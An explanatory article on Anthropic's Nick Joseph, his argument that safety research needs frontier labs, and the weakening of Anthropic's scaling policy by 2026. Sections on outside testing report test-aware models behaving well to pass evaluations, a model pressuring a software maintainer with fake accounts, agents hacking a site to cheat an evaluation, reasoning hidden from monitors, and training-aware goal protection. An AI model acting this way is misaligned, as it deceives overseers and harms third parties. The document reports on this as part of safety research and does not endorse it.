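# Nick Joseph on AI racing and the case for safety-focused frontier labs

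## Who is Nick Joseph, and why did he join Anthropic at its start?

Nick Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and has worked there since it began. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. Joseph argues that a company worried about AI causing a catastrophe should still build models as capable as its rivals', because that lets it do better safety research, set an example for other developers and inform policy. He made this case most fully on 30 May 2024, in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

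The objection to Joseph's position is that if very capable AI could be disastrous, someone whose job is to make AI more capable seems to be bringing the disaster nearer. The objection is more awkward because he entered the field out of worry about AI.

### Pretraining, scaling and the race

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability anyone has reached. In 2024, Wiblin named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as the three biggest AI companies. Their language models go through several stages of training, and Joseph's team handles the one in which the model learns to predict text. The model works through an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and predicts the next word at each point. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, to raise the probability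 of the word that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next word.

The pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so other teams fine-tune it to answer questions and behave as people want. Joseph told Wiblin that pretraining had historically taken most of the computing power, perhaps 99% in many cases, but that describes the years before 2024 and is a poor guide to 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that models learned to solve science problems and write code, among other things, through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards for good results.

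Engineers track the progress of pretraining with a number called the loss. It is the average of −log *p* over a long stretch of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, the same quantity on a more readable scale, would be 4, meaning the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Kaplan points out that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

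This is a business as well as a science because the loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more. Extra computing power ("compute") lets them train a model with more parameters on more text. A bigger model can hold more patterns, and more text contains more patterns to learn, including rare ones. Researchers found that multiplying compute and data by a given factor cuts the loss by a similar percentage each time, a pattern they call scaling laws. If ten times the compute cut the loss by 8% (an invented figure), another tenfold increase should cut it by roughly 8% again, so a company can estimate how good its next model will be before paying for it. The laws are based on observation and aren't guaranteed to keep holding.

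According to Joseph, researchers had trained a series of small models, up to GPT-2, and had seen that performance improved very predictably with compute. That gave OpenAI the confidence to train GPT-3, which was expensive by the standards of the time and was released in 2020. Many of the people who did the work later went to Anthropic.

At every step since, Joseph said, plenty of people have wrongly predicted that the next increase in scale would not help. He thinks the idea is unintuitive, since nobody educates a child by having it read the whole internet. A more practical reason, he said, is that large training runs are hard to get right, and a mistake in one looks just like a limit to scaling, because in both cases the model fails to improve with more compute. Part of the skill in his job is telling the two apart. He granted that pretraining on ever more data will not by itself make models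 superhuman at some tasks.

All of this is capabilities work, which makes models more able rather than safer. The worry is that such work speeds up a lab's rivals as well as the lab. Racing dynamics are the ways competition pushes AI developers to move faster, or take less care, than each would choose alone. The commercial part of the mechanism appears in Joseph's September 2025 interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The summary *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a loop in which better models make better products, the products bring in revenue, and the revenue buys the compute for still better models. A company that pauses for the sake of safety therefore risks losing the money for its next model as well as time.

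Wiblin told Joseph that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and whom Wiblin had interviewed earlier in 2024, is strongly against people taking capabilities jobs, especially at the leading companies, because those jobs leave everyone less time to solve the safety problems. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His resignation post isn't evidence of how much any company speeds up the others, but it does show that someone can do the kind of work Joseph leads, share his fear of the outcome, and conclude that the work is wrong.

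### From GiveWell to OpenAI

Joseph first heard the argument about AI risk as an intern at GiveWell, a non-profit that evaluates charities to find where donations do the most good. He was learning about global health and planned to do a PhD in economics and work on poverty. A few people there told him he should worry about AI safety, because superintelligent systems would arrive at some point and could be very dangerous. He left that summer thinking they were crazy, and his family wasn't impressed by the argument either.

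But the idea interested him, so he kept arguing about it. He says he felt he had lost every debate but was still not fully convinced. After a few years, he decided the case was strong enough for him to work in AI. Another reason was that the economics route had turned out to be longer, harder and less likely to succeed than he had expected.

He went to Vicarious, a company that had set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do more or less whatever a human can) and had since turned to robotics. There he learned to do machine-learning research by working on computer vision. One of his tasks, which he worked on for years, was to get a system to locate an object so that a robot could pick it up and drop it in a box.

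Staff at 80,000 Hours gave Joseph some quick career coaching around the time of his internship and were among those who urged him towards AI. While he was at Vicarious, the organisation contacted him again and told him, more pushily, to work directly on safety now. Joseph says he would otherwise have been happy to keep learning for a while. Readers of the interview should know that Wiblin, the interviewer, works for 80,000 Hours, though he had not realised how much it had influenced Joseph's career.

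Joseph thought OpenAI was doing by far the best safety research of the time, so he applied to its safety team. OpenAI rejected him twice. Vicarious let him spend half his working hours reading safety papers, and he tried some research of his own without really knowing where to begin. To stay motivated, he wrote summaries and opinions of papers for safety researcher Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter. OpenAI accepted him when he applied a third time.

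He spent about eight months on the OpenAI safety team, mostly studying models that write computer code. After his work with the robot and the box, he found it shockingly easy that a model could learn to write code just by being given some compute and trained on code. He also found it "pretty scary" because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Much of AI research consists of writing programs and running experiments with them, so a model that writes good code could take over part of the work of building its successor, and the successor could take over more. Joseph saw code models as the first step on that path and wanted to know where they were heading so that safety researchers could decide what to work on.

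Then all the leaders of the safety team left OpenAI, most of them to start Anthropic. Joseph trusted them on safety and felt close to their values and mission. Safety was the main reason he had been at OpenAI, so he followed them. In explaining why he joined, he doesn't mention the argument that safety research needs frontier models. He makes the broader case for his job later in the interview, when Wiblin raises Mowshowitz's objection. By then he had been doing the job for years.

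### How a safety researcher came to lead pretraining

Anthropic had no code when Joseph arrived. Everyone was building the infrastructure to train models, and he found he could contribute most by making the training efficient. He learned some of this by watching Tom Brown, who had spread GPT-3's training across many processors. When Joseph was working on the same problem, Brown scheduled an eight-hour meeting and let Joseph watch him write the program. They worked in different time zones, so Joseph would continue alone while Brown was off, and they would meet again the next day.

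Making training more efficient is capabilities work. If engineers get twice as much training out of the same machines, the model improves about as much as if they had bought twice as many machines. Better training methods have a similar effect because they reach a lower loss with no extra compute. Anthropic uses the term "effective compute" for a measure that accounts for both hardware and better methods. So Joseph went from studying the growth of capabilities to causing it, apparently because a new company needed the work and he was good at it.

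Joseph became a manager when the pretraining team had five people, and by May 2024 he was managing more than 40. When Wiblin introduced him as head of training, Joseph corrected him, saying that he was in charge of only pretraining and that others handled fine-tuning. He still led the pretraining team in May 2026, when Quartz (2026) reported on a new recruit.

Joseph does not defend such a job as a way to build skills for later safety work, though that defence is common. He told Wiblin that he was "pretty sceptical" of taking capabilities roles for that purpose, and on this point he probably agreed with Mowshowitz. The field is so young that a newcomer can contribute without long study, and it is growing so fast that the best time to have an effect is early. He guessed that only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, against thousands by 2024, and he thought he could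 have had far more impact in 2021, even though he had since got better at the work. He therefore has to defend capabilities work by its direct effects, and he cannot easily argue that those are small. Asked what limited progress at Anthropic in 2024, he named people and time ahead of compute and data, and if skilled people are scarce, each one who joins a pretraining team matters.

### Is he a co-founder of Anthropic?

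Introducing the interview, Wiblin calls Joseph "one of the original cofounders of Anthropic". The description is understandable, since Joseph was at Anthropic from the beginning and belonged to the small group who left OpenAI around the same time as Dario and Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive and president. Joseph describes his role more modestly, saying that the safety leads left to start Anthropic and he "also went to join". Elsewhere he refers to Brown as one of the founders, without including himself.

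Nick Joseph is not on Anthropic's own list of co-founders. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the public. The statement lists seven co-founders, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah and Jack Clark. Benjamin Mann has been at the company since its founding and people often call him a co-founder, but Anthropic does not count him as one because he does not belong to the founders' holding company.

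Joseph is therefore an early employee, not a co-founder, and Quartz also describes him as an early hire. The distinction matters because the founders' holding company decides how a controlling class of Anthropic's shares will vote. When Joseph explains why Anthropic should be at the frontier, he speaks as a senior manager with a large part in building the models, and the founders may act for different reasons.

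### The record of his views

Almost everything Joseph has said in public about racing and safety comes from the 2024 interview. Much of it concerns Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties safety precautions to the dangerous abilities of its models, and Joseph said at the start that designing the policy was not his direct role. He defended capabilities work more briefly near the end, after Wiblin invited him to make a pitch for working at Anthropic. The episode *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with Nick Joseph* on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, is the same recording.

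The Y Combinator interview of 30 September 2025 is mainly about engineering but briefly covers alignment. According to *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, Summify's summary of the conversation, Joseph described alignment as getting AI to share human goals. Developers do most of this work after pretraining, where they can try things quickly, but the summary raises the possibility that building alignment into pretraining would make it more robust. If it would, a safety-minded person has a reason to join a pretraining team that the 2024 interview does not develop. Joseph also treated the questions of whose values a model should have and how to keep AGI under democratic control as unsolved.

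He had come to see the stakes as larger. In 2024 he asked Wiblin to imagine everyone in the world being able to start a company of a million brilliant workers. By the Y Combinator interview, he thought science fiction underestimates AGI because it tends to show one robot when there could be a billion copies.

*Anthropic Lands OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy to Supercharge Claude Pre-Training* quotes his only known later statement, a post on X from May 2026. In it he welcomes Karpathy, who was to build a group using Claude to speed up pretraining research, but does not mention racing or the self-improvement that had worried him at OpenAI. His case for safety-focused frontier labs therefore dates from May 2024, before most of the events that are now relevant to it.

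## Why does he think safety research needs a lab that builds frontier models?

Mowshowitz's objection treats safety and capabilities as separate efforts in a race. Joseph rejects that picture. He told Wiblin that the two are "really intertwined" and that a lot of safety work relies on capabilities advances. He never laid out the argument formally, but his remarks to 80,000 Hours come to this:

1. Researchers can study some risks only in models able to show them, so safety work often has to wait for an advance in capabilities.
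2. Researchers can aim safety work better the closer models come to AGI.
3. Some safety work is a long series of steps, each waiting on the one before, so it has to start years ahead.
4. Safety researchers therefore need the most capable models of the day, from now until AGI.

His case for Anthropic also depends on the premise that safety researchers will have frontier models only if a company that cares about safety builds them. Joseph doesn't argue for this premise, which was more plausible in May 2024 than it is now.

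His example for the first premise is a weakness that one of Anthropic's safety teams could find only once models accepted very long inputs. It's a fair example, though the same advance also created the weakness. Deception is a better example, because a model too weak to attempt it gives developers no warning. Joseph hopes that less capable models will try to deceive their testers and fail, which would warn developers before they build a model that succeeds.

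### From toy models to the Golden Gate Bridge

When Wiblin asked which safety research pleased him most, Joseph began with interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. In Anthropic's early days, its interpretability team studied one-layer transformers. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Commercial models have many layers, but a one-layer model is simple enough for a person to trace much of what it does. By May 2024 the team had found meaningful patterns, called features, in the activations of Claude 3, a model the public was using.

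To find features, researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations *x* at some point in the model as a sum, *x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a fixed pattern and nearly all the *a*'s are zero for any one piece of text. They then look at which texts make a particular *a* large. One feature was strongest on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. A pattern could accompany a subject without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers added more of this feature's pattern to the activations while the model ran, and Claude talked about the bridge more. Wiblin remembered Claude noticing that it had gone off topic, trying to return to the question, and bringing up the bridge again.

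In Joseph's view, the change in behaviour made it more certain that the team had really found something. Later work supports this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, describes two features that were both active when a model was asked the colour of grass. By the usual checks, both seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature was for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it made the model give the code for blue when asked for the code for green.

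This partly supports Joseph's view. The early work didn't need a frontier lab, since a university can train a one-layer model. But one of his favourite discoveries in Claude was a feature for faulty or insecure code, which researchers could change to stop the model from writing the fault. A toy model can't program, so it wouldn't have this feature. Researchers also had to try the method on a large model to know whether it would work there. Joseph granted that features probably couldn't yet solve major safety problems directly.

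Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

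One of Lindsey's reasons bears on Joseph's first premise. Developers look for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nobody could have measured this change in a 2024 model. So the long-term programme Joseph praised has lost priority, but the work replacing it depends even more on having the newest models. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

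### The safety team's two weeks

Joseph also described an episode from before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, when several problems came up at once and his team had nobody free for one critical research project. At a company offsite, he asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, to help. Perez and most of his team started on the problem there and worked on it for the next two weeks. Joseph said this helped convince him that he was "maybe not doing evil", because he took it as a sign that the safety team also thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

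Perez's safety team would hardly have given the pretraining team two weeks if it thought their work was harmful. But it would probably have helped whether or not Joseph's theory is right. Its members had chosen to work at a company that builds frontier models, so they were unlikely to be strongly opposed to such work, and a colleague was asking for help in an emergency. Even if they all shared Joseph's view, it could be wrong. The episode also shows a drawback of the intertwining he describes, since most of a safety team spent two weeks on capabilities research.

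Joseph advises anyone considering a capabilities job to ask safety researchers both inside and outside the lab. The outsiders' answers would be more informative, because those researchers haven't already decided to join.

### One company or several?

Safety researchers could also get access to frontier models by working at several companies, and Wiblin suggested that this might spread what they learn. If they all work at Anthropic, the best safety techniques could stay there while another company builds the most capable models. Joseph thinks the benefits of working together are too large to give up. He said that five people on a team can do far more than five people working separately and unable to talk, who would duplicate each other's work and never build the trust they need to put their ideas into practice.

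That comparison is a bit loaded, because safety researchers at five companies would have colleagues of their own and could read each other's papers. His reasoning suits a field of a few dozen people, but by his own rough estimate thousands were working on AI safety and related problems by 2024, enough for more than one good team. Gathering people in one place also takes them from other places, as it did from OpenAI when Anthropic began. More recently, Joe Carlsmith left a job at a major funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character, as he described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

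Joseph responds to the worry that safety techniques will stay stuck inside one company by saying that Anthropic publishes its safety research. He expects that many papers in the field would each take about a week to reproduce. The interpretability paper on Claude was a partial exception. Anthropic kept the details of the model confidential, so others could try the method on their own models but couldn't get the same features. When Joseph described learning from Tom Brown, he also said that watching someone work teaches you small things they would never mention if you asked for advice. That is a good reason for people to work in the same room, but it also suggests that other companies won't learn everything from papers.

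Joseph would judge safety work by its findings, whatever the arrangement. He said that when AGI is close, it won't matter how many processors or people a company assigned to safety, only what they found and how effective they were. Companies already judge product teams by results such as revenue and users. A safety team could use plenty of staff and computing power and learn nothing. Joseph admitted that safety results are fuzzier and harder to measure, and the closest he came to offering a measure was publishing a lot of good papers. But the company chooses what to publish, and a good paper doesn't necessarily make any model safer.

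### Were the existing models enough?

Wiblin put to Joseph an objection he had heard from others, who questioned the need to train Claude 4 when researchers were nowhere near exhausting the safety work they could do on existing models. Five years earlier, they argued, it had been hard to tell which safety research would be useful, but by 2024 there was a great deal of valuable work to do on Claude 2 or Claude 3.

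Joseph agreed that there was a lot of safety work to do with current models. But he expects the last year before AGI to produce the best-targeted work, and hopes it will also produce the most, even though the least time will be left. Work that has to be done one step after another won't fit into that year. He argued that researchers should therefore start now and prepare to use that last year well.

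He seems right that later models give researchers better targets. Someone who had stayed with Claude 3 could not have seen how much reasoning the 2026 models do silently. But his reply doesn't show that anyone gains from Claude 4 arriving sooner. If every model from Claude 4 to the first AGI came a year early, researchers would have the same time with each new model but a year less overall, which would hurt slow sequential work most. His argument is a reason for safety researchers to have the best existing models, but not a reason to build better ones.

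Joseph's research argument assumes that other companies will go on much as they would have without Anthropic. If that is true, Anthropic's models give its researchers better material without bringing AGI much closer. He has to defend this claim about competition separately.

### Access without building

Joseph did not argue for the premise that safety researchers need to build frontier models themselves. They may need such models, but they can sometimes study ones that other people build.

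Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) of a model by the Chinese company Z.ai from the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for signs of working against their developers, read transcripts of ordinary tests of this model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that it occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. It might consider, for instance, that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. In these cases it seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developer wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep its goals intact. This is the sort of risk that Joseph thinks requires an advanced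 model to study, and the researchers found it in a model they hadn't built.

Free models lag behind frontier models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Both could build complete cyberattacks without human help. A five-month lag would be a large part of the final year that Joseph expects to matter most.

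Outsiders can also test models whose weights they don't have. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers later replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test.

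Testing from outside gets difficult if a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, since its behaviour then doesn't show what it would do otherwise. Anthropic had already met this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an internal pattern for awareness of being in a test, roughly the Golden Gate Bridge operation in reverse, the rate rose to about 8%, even though the subtraction only partly removed the awareness.

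*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the same problem, done while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description, rewarding both when the rebuilt activations matched the originals. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A description can be wrong even when the match is good, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

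Both studies require access to a model's internals, which ordinary customers don't have. But researchers can do this kind of work on models their employer didn't train. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code along with versions for popular open models. Goodfire is an interpretability company, not a frontier lab, and its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies cheating for reward and a way to detect the cheating as it happens.

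Models are hardest for outsiders to study during training. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for reasoning like GLM-5.3's throughout training, when it is most worrying, but outsiders can't do that by downloading the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case, citing an incident in July 2026 when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. That behaviour arose long before the final version of a model, which until recently was often all that outside evaluators could test.

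Companies have begun to give evaluators earlier access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 frontier developers promised evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Two months later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the project but wrote that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

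If such arrangements grow, safety researchers could get much of what Joseph wants for them from models that other companies build. They would need those companies' permission, and a pilot can end. Anthropic's researchers also need permission, but from an employer that, if Joseph is right, shares their aims. That is a real advantage of building frontier models, though a narrower one than Joseph needed to make his case in 2024.

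Joseph's research argument also doesn't require the lab to be in the lead, because a lab a few months behind would have models able to show most of the same risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic commented in 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place", and that Dario Amodei later conceded the company could have handled the remark better. Joseph did not make this claim in the 2024 interview.

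## How is one lab supposed to change its rivals and the law, and has it?

Safety researchers can increasingly study models that other companies build, so Joseph's case now depends more on whether Anthropic can change how those companies behave. He hoped it would do this partly by example, by showing that a company can build frontier models while putting safety first and by publishing its methods for others to copy. Rivals that took less care would then have less excuse. He didn't promise much from this, and told 80,000 Hours that it is "hard to be accountable for what other places do".

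He also hoped to influence the law. In 2024 nobody really knew which tests or precautions a government should require. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each tried out rules on themselves and reported the results, lawmakers could learn from them. Joseph said that company rules can't replace regulation, because only a law binds companies that have no rules of their own. He wanted outside auditors eventually, but said there weren't yet any that everyone trusted to certify, for example, that a model can't copy itself across the internet.

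Both hopes rest largely on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), first published in September 2023.

### Red lines and yellow lines

The policy Joseph described in May 2024 had safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 3 was at level 2, meaning it posed no real risk of catastrophe. Beyond that, Anthropic listed dangerous abilities that it called red lines. A model would cross one if, for instance, it let a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction as easily as an expert could.

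Anthropic promised not to train such a model until it had the right precautions. For level 3, it would need security good enough to stop criminals, though probably not governments, from stealing the model's parameters. Experts would also try as hard as they could to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic would not release it until the safeguards held.

A test for the red line itself would come too late, because any model that passed it would already be dangerous. Anthropic therefore wrote easier tests, which Joseph called yellow lines. Some were multiple-choice questions about biology. Others checked whether people did better on relevant tasks with Claude than with a search engine. To test for autonomy, testers gave the model tasks such as adding an exploitable flaw to popular open-source code or writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines. If a model crossed a yellow line,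 Anthropic could bring in the next level's precautions or stop training. It could also conclude that the test was bad and go to its board for a better one.

Anthropic planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold gap between the yellow and red lines. If a model fell just short of the yellow line, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and would still have to grow another 1.5 times to reach the red line. Mowshowitz thought this margin was too thin because abilities sometimes jump. Joseph found it reasonable but admitted that nobody really knew how far apart the lines were.

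### Why he liked the policy

People who disagree about AI can agree on a policy like this. Someone who thinks models will never be dangerous can accept precautions that apply only once a test finds danger, because they expect that never to happen. Joseph granted that some sceptics wouldn't even discuss it, but he thought the large labs had mostly accepted it.

Joseph also liked the RSP's effect inside Anthropic. It put safety teams under the same pressure to succeed as product teams, which bring in no revenue if they fail. Anthropic couldn't sell a level 3 model until the safety teams had succeeded, however hard they had tried. Their work was due when a model reached level 3 abilities rather than on a set date, so about once a week someone from a safety team asked Joseph when that would happen.

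There is some evidence that this worked. In May 2025, Anthropic brought in level 3 safeguards, including programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the later rewriting of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse in this way without something very much like the RSP. The safeguards needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the RSP showed them all that the company wanted this done. Karnofsky isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort.

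But Joseph didn't mention that the commercial pressure also gives everyone at a company a reason to hope a test finds nothing, since a bad result could stop the company from selling its product. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the worst abilities, or that precautions were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Joseph's biggest worry about the policy was that testers might not try hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, and the policy itself gave them a motive not to try.

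### What he predicted

When Wiblin asked people on Twitter for their doubts about RSPs, the most common was that nothing stops a company from dropping one when it matters. Joseph replied that the board, the leadership and the employees would all have to go along with it. He said he would refuse to train a model if told to ignore the RSP, and that his team would refuse if he agreed. He found it hard to imagine anyone proposing to skip the policy to make money.

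Wiblin then pointed out that at higher levels the RSP would call for security against the best government hackers, which nobody knew how to provide. He expected strong pressure to weaken the policy then. Joseph said Anthropic should instead pause and put all its effort into safety and security. If that failed, it should make the case to governments and other companies that the danger was real. He was optimistic that the danger would be very clear by then.

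The RSP also had a clause allowing Anthropic to go ahead in some circumstances if a less careful competitor was outpacing it. Joseph called this a last resort and not a loophole. He also said people should lose trust in the company if it changed the policy in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks".

### Did rivals follow Anthropic?

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed about a week before Joseph's interview. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its RSP, counts both as successes and says that they came "within a few months", though DeepMind took about eight. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did, and say that many of them used the RSP as a model.

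Anthropic didn't come up with the idea alone, though. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had promoted it first. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch it, well before he joined Anthropic, though he already had a tie to the company through his wife, Daniela Amodei. The order of events doesn't show whether OpenAI and DeepMind adopted frameworks because METR's idea persuaded them, because Anthropic had gone first, or because governments were starting to ask questions.

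Anthropic probably did make adoption easier, because a company that sells frontier models can show that a rule is workable, while a non-profit can only propose it. Rivals then also have a text to copy. Safeguards are better evidence of influence than frameworks, which can be little more than documents. Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced filters against bioweapons similar to its own.

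### What lawmakers took from the frameworks

By February 2026, lawmakers in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires developers to report regularly on catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund describe the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for these rules. The laws are close to what Joseph had hoped for, and they address part of his worry about companies without an RSP, since the companies they cover must now write something like one.

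The laws don't go nearly as far as the RSP did in 2024. They mostly require labs to have a policy, without the RSP's red lines. Karnofsky writes that requirements to have a policy like an RSP make up much of the most promising regulation, but that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious precautions or a pause.

He thinks this is because it is much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does. If so, Joseph was right that a frontier lab's example can help make law. But by the same reasoning, a precaution that no company adopts voluntarily is unlikely to become law, so it matters a good deal when the most careful company decides it can't promise one.

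### Version 3

Joseph hoped the RSP would become more concrete over time, but in several ways it became less so. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't good enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Wiblin had cited that commitment in the interview as one that Anthropic could keep only by pausing.

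The largest change came with version 3, on 24 February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that Anthropic might have to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 3 has no such general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's level 3 protections remain in the first group, but strong security against governments is now only a recommendation for the industry.

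Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Joseph made much the same argument against an early pause in 2024.

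The other reasons are more damaging to his theory. The RSP was supposed to produce clear evidence of danger that Anthropic could take to governments and rivals. But Anthropic says its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long trial in a real laboratory. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already out. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also cites RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible".

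Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead anyway. It also publishes non-binding safety goals for itself. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, which no other frontier company produces in such a structured way, but they point out that Anthropic is still largely assessing itself.

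Their history of the outpacing clause shows how far the policy moved:

| Version | What Anthropic could do if others took less care |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Lower its precautions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
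| February 2026 | Start from a lower set of precautions, and add stronger ones if rivals have them or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

Joseph's "last resort" fairly describes the 2023 clause, which was in force when he spoke, but by 2026 the emergency exception had become the normal case.

### How his predictions held up

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have skipped the RSP to sell a particular model, so Joseph's narrowest prediction still holds. But he was answering people who feared that the company would drop the promise when it became inconvenient, and they were closer to the truth. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Keeping up with competitors isn't quite the same motive as making money, but a lab that falls behind loses revenue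 too. Employees' willingness to refuse to break the policy didn't help much once the board had changed it.

Joseph said that Anthropic should pause if it couldn't provide security against governments, but the company's policy now contradicts him. Karnofsky thinks that slowing down for this purpose, possibly for years, would be a bad idea for Anthropic unless other developers did the same. He allows that a pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want the company to be bound to pause. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did in November 2026 when it put off training its next model.

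By Joseph's own standard, Anthropic hasn't lost the right to be trusted, but only because the standard is too easy to meet, since hardly any change strikes everyone as silly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't have kept.

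They also say they never thought a pause was likely. If they are right, the original promise was worth much less than Joseph believed, and there was reason for distrust well before February 2026. Karnofsky accepts some of this. He wishes the first RSP had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and says Anthropic is responsible for the misunderstanding.

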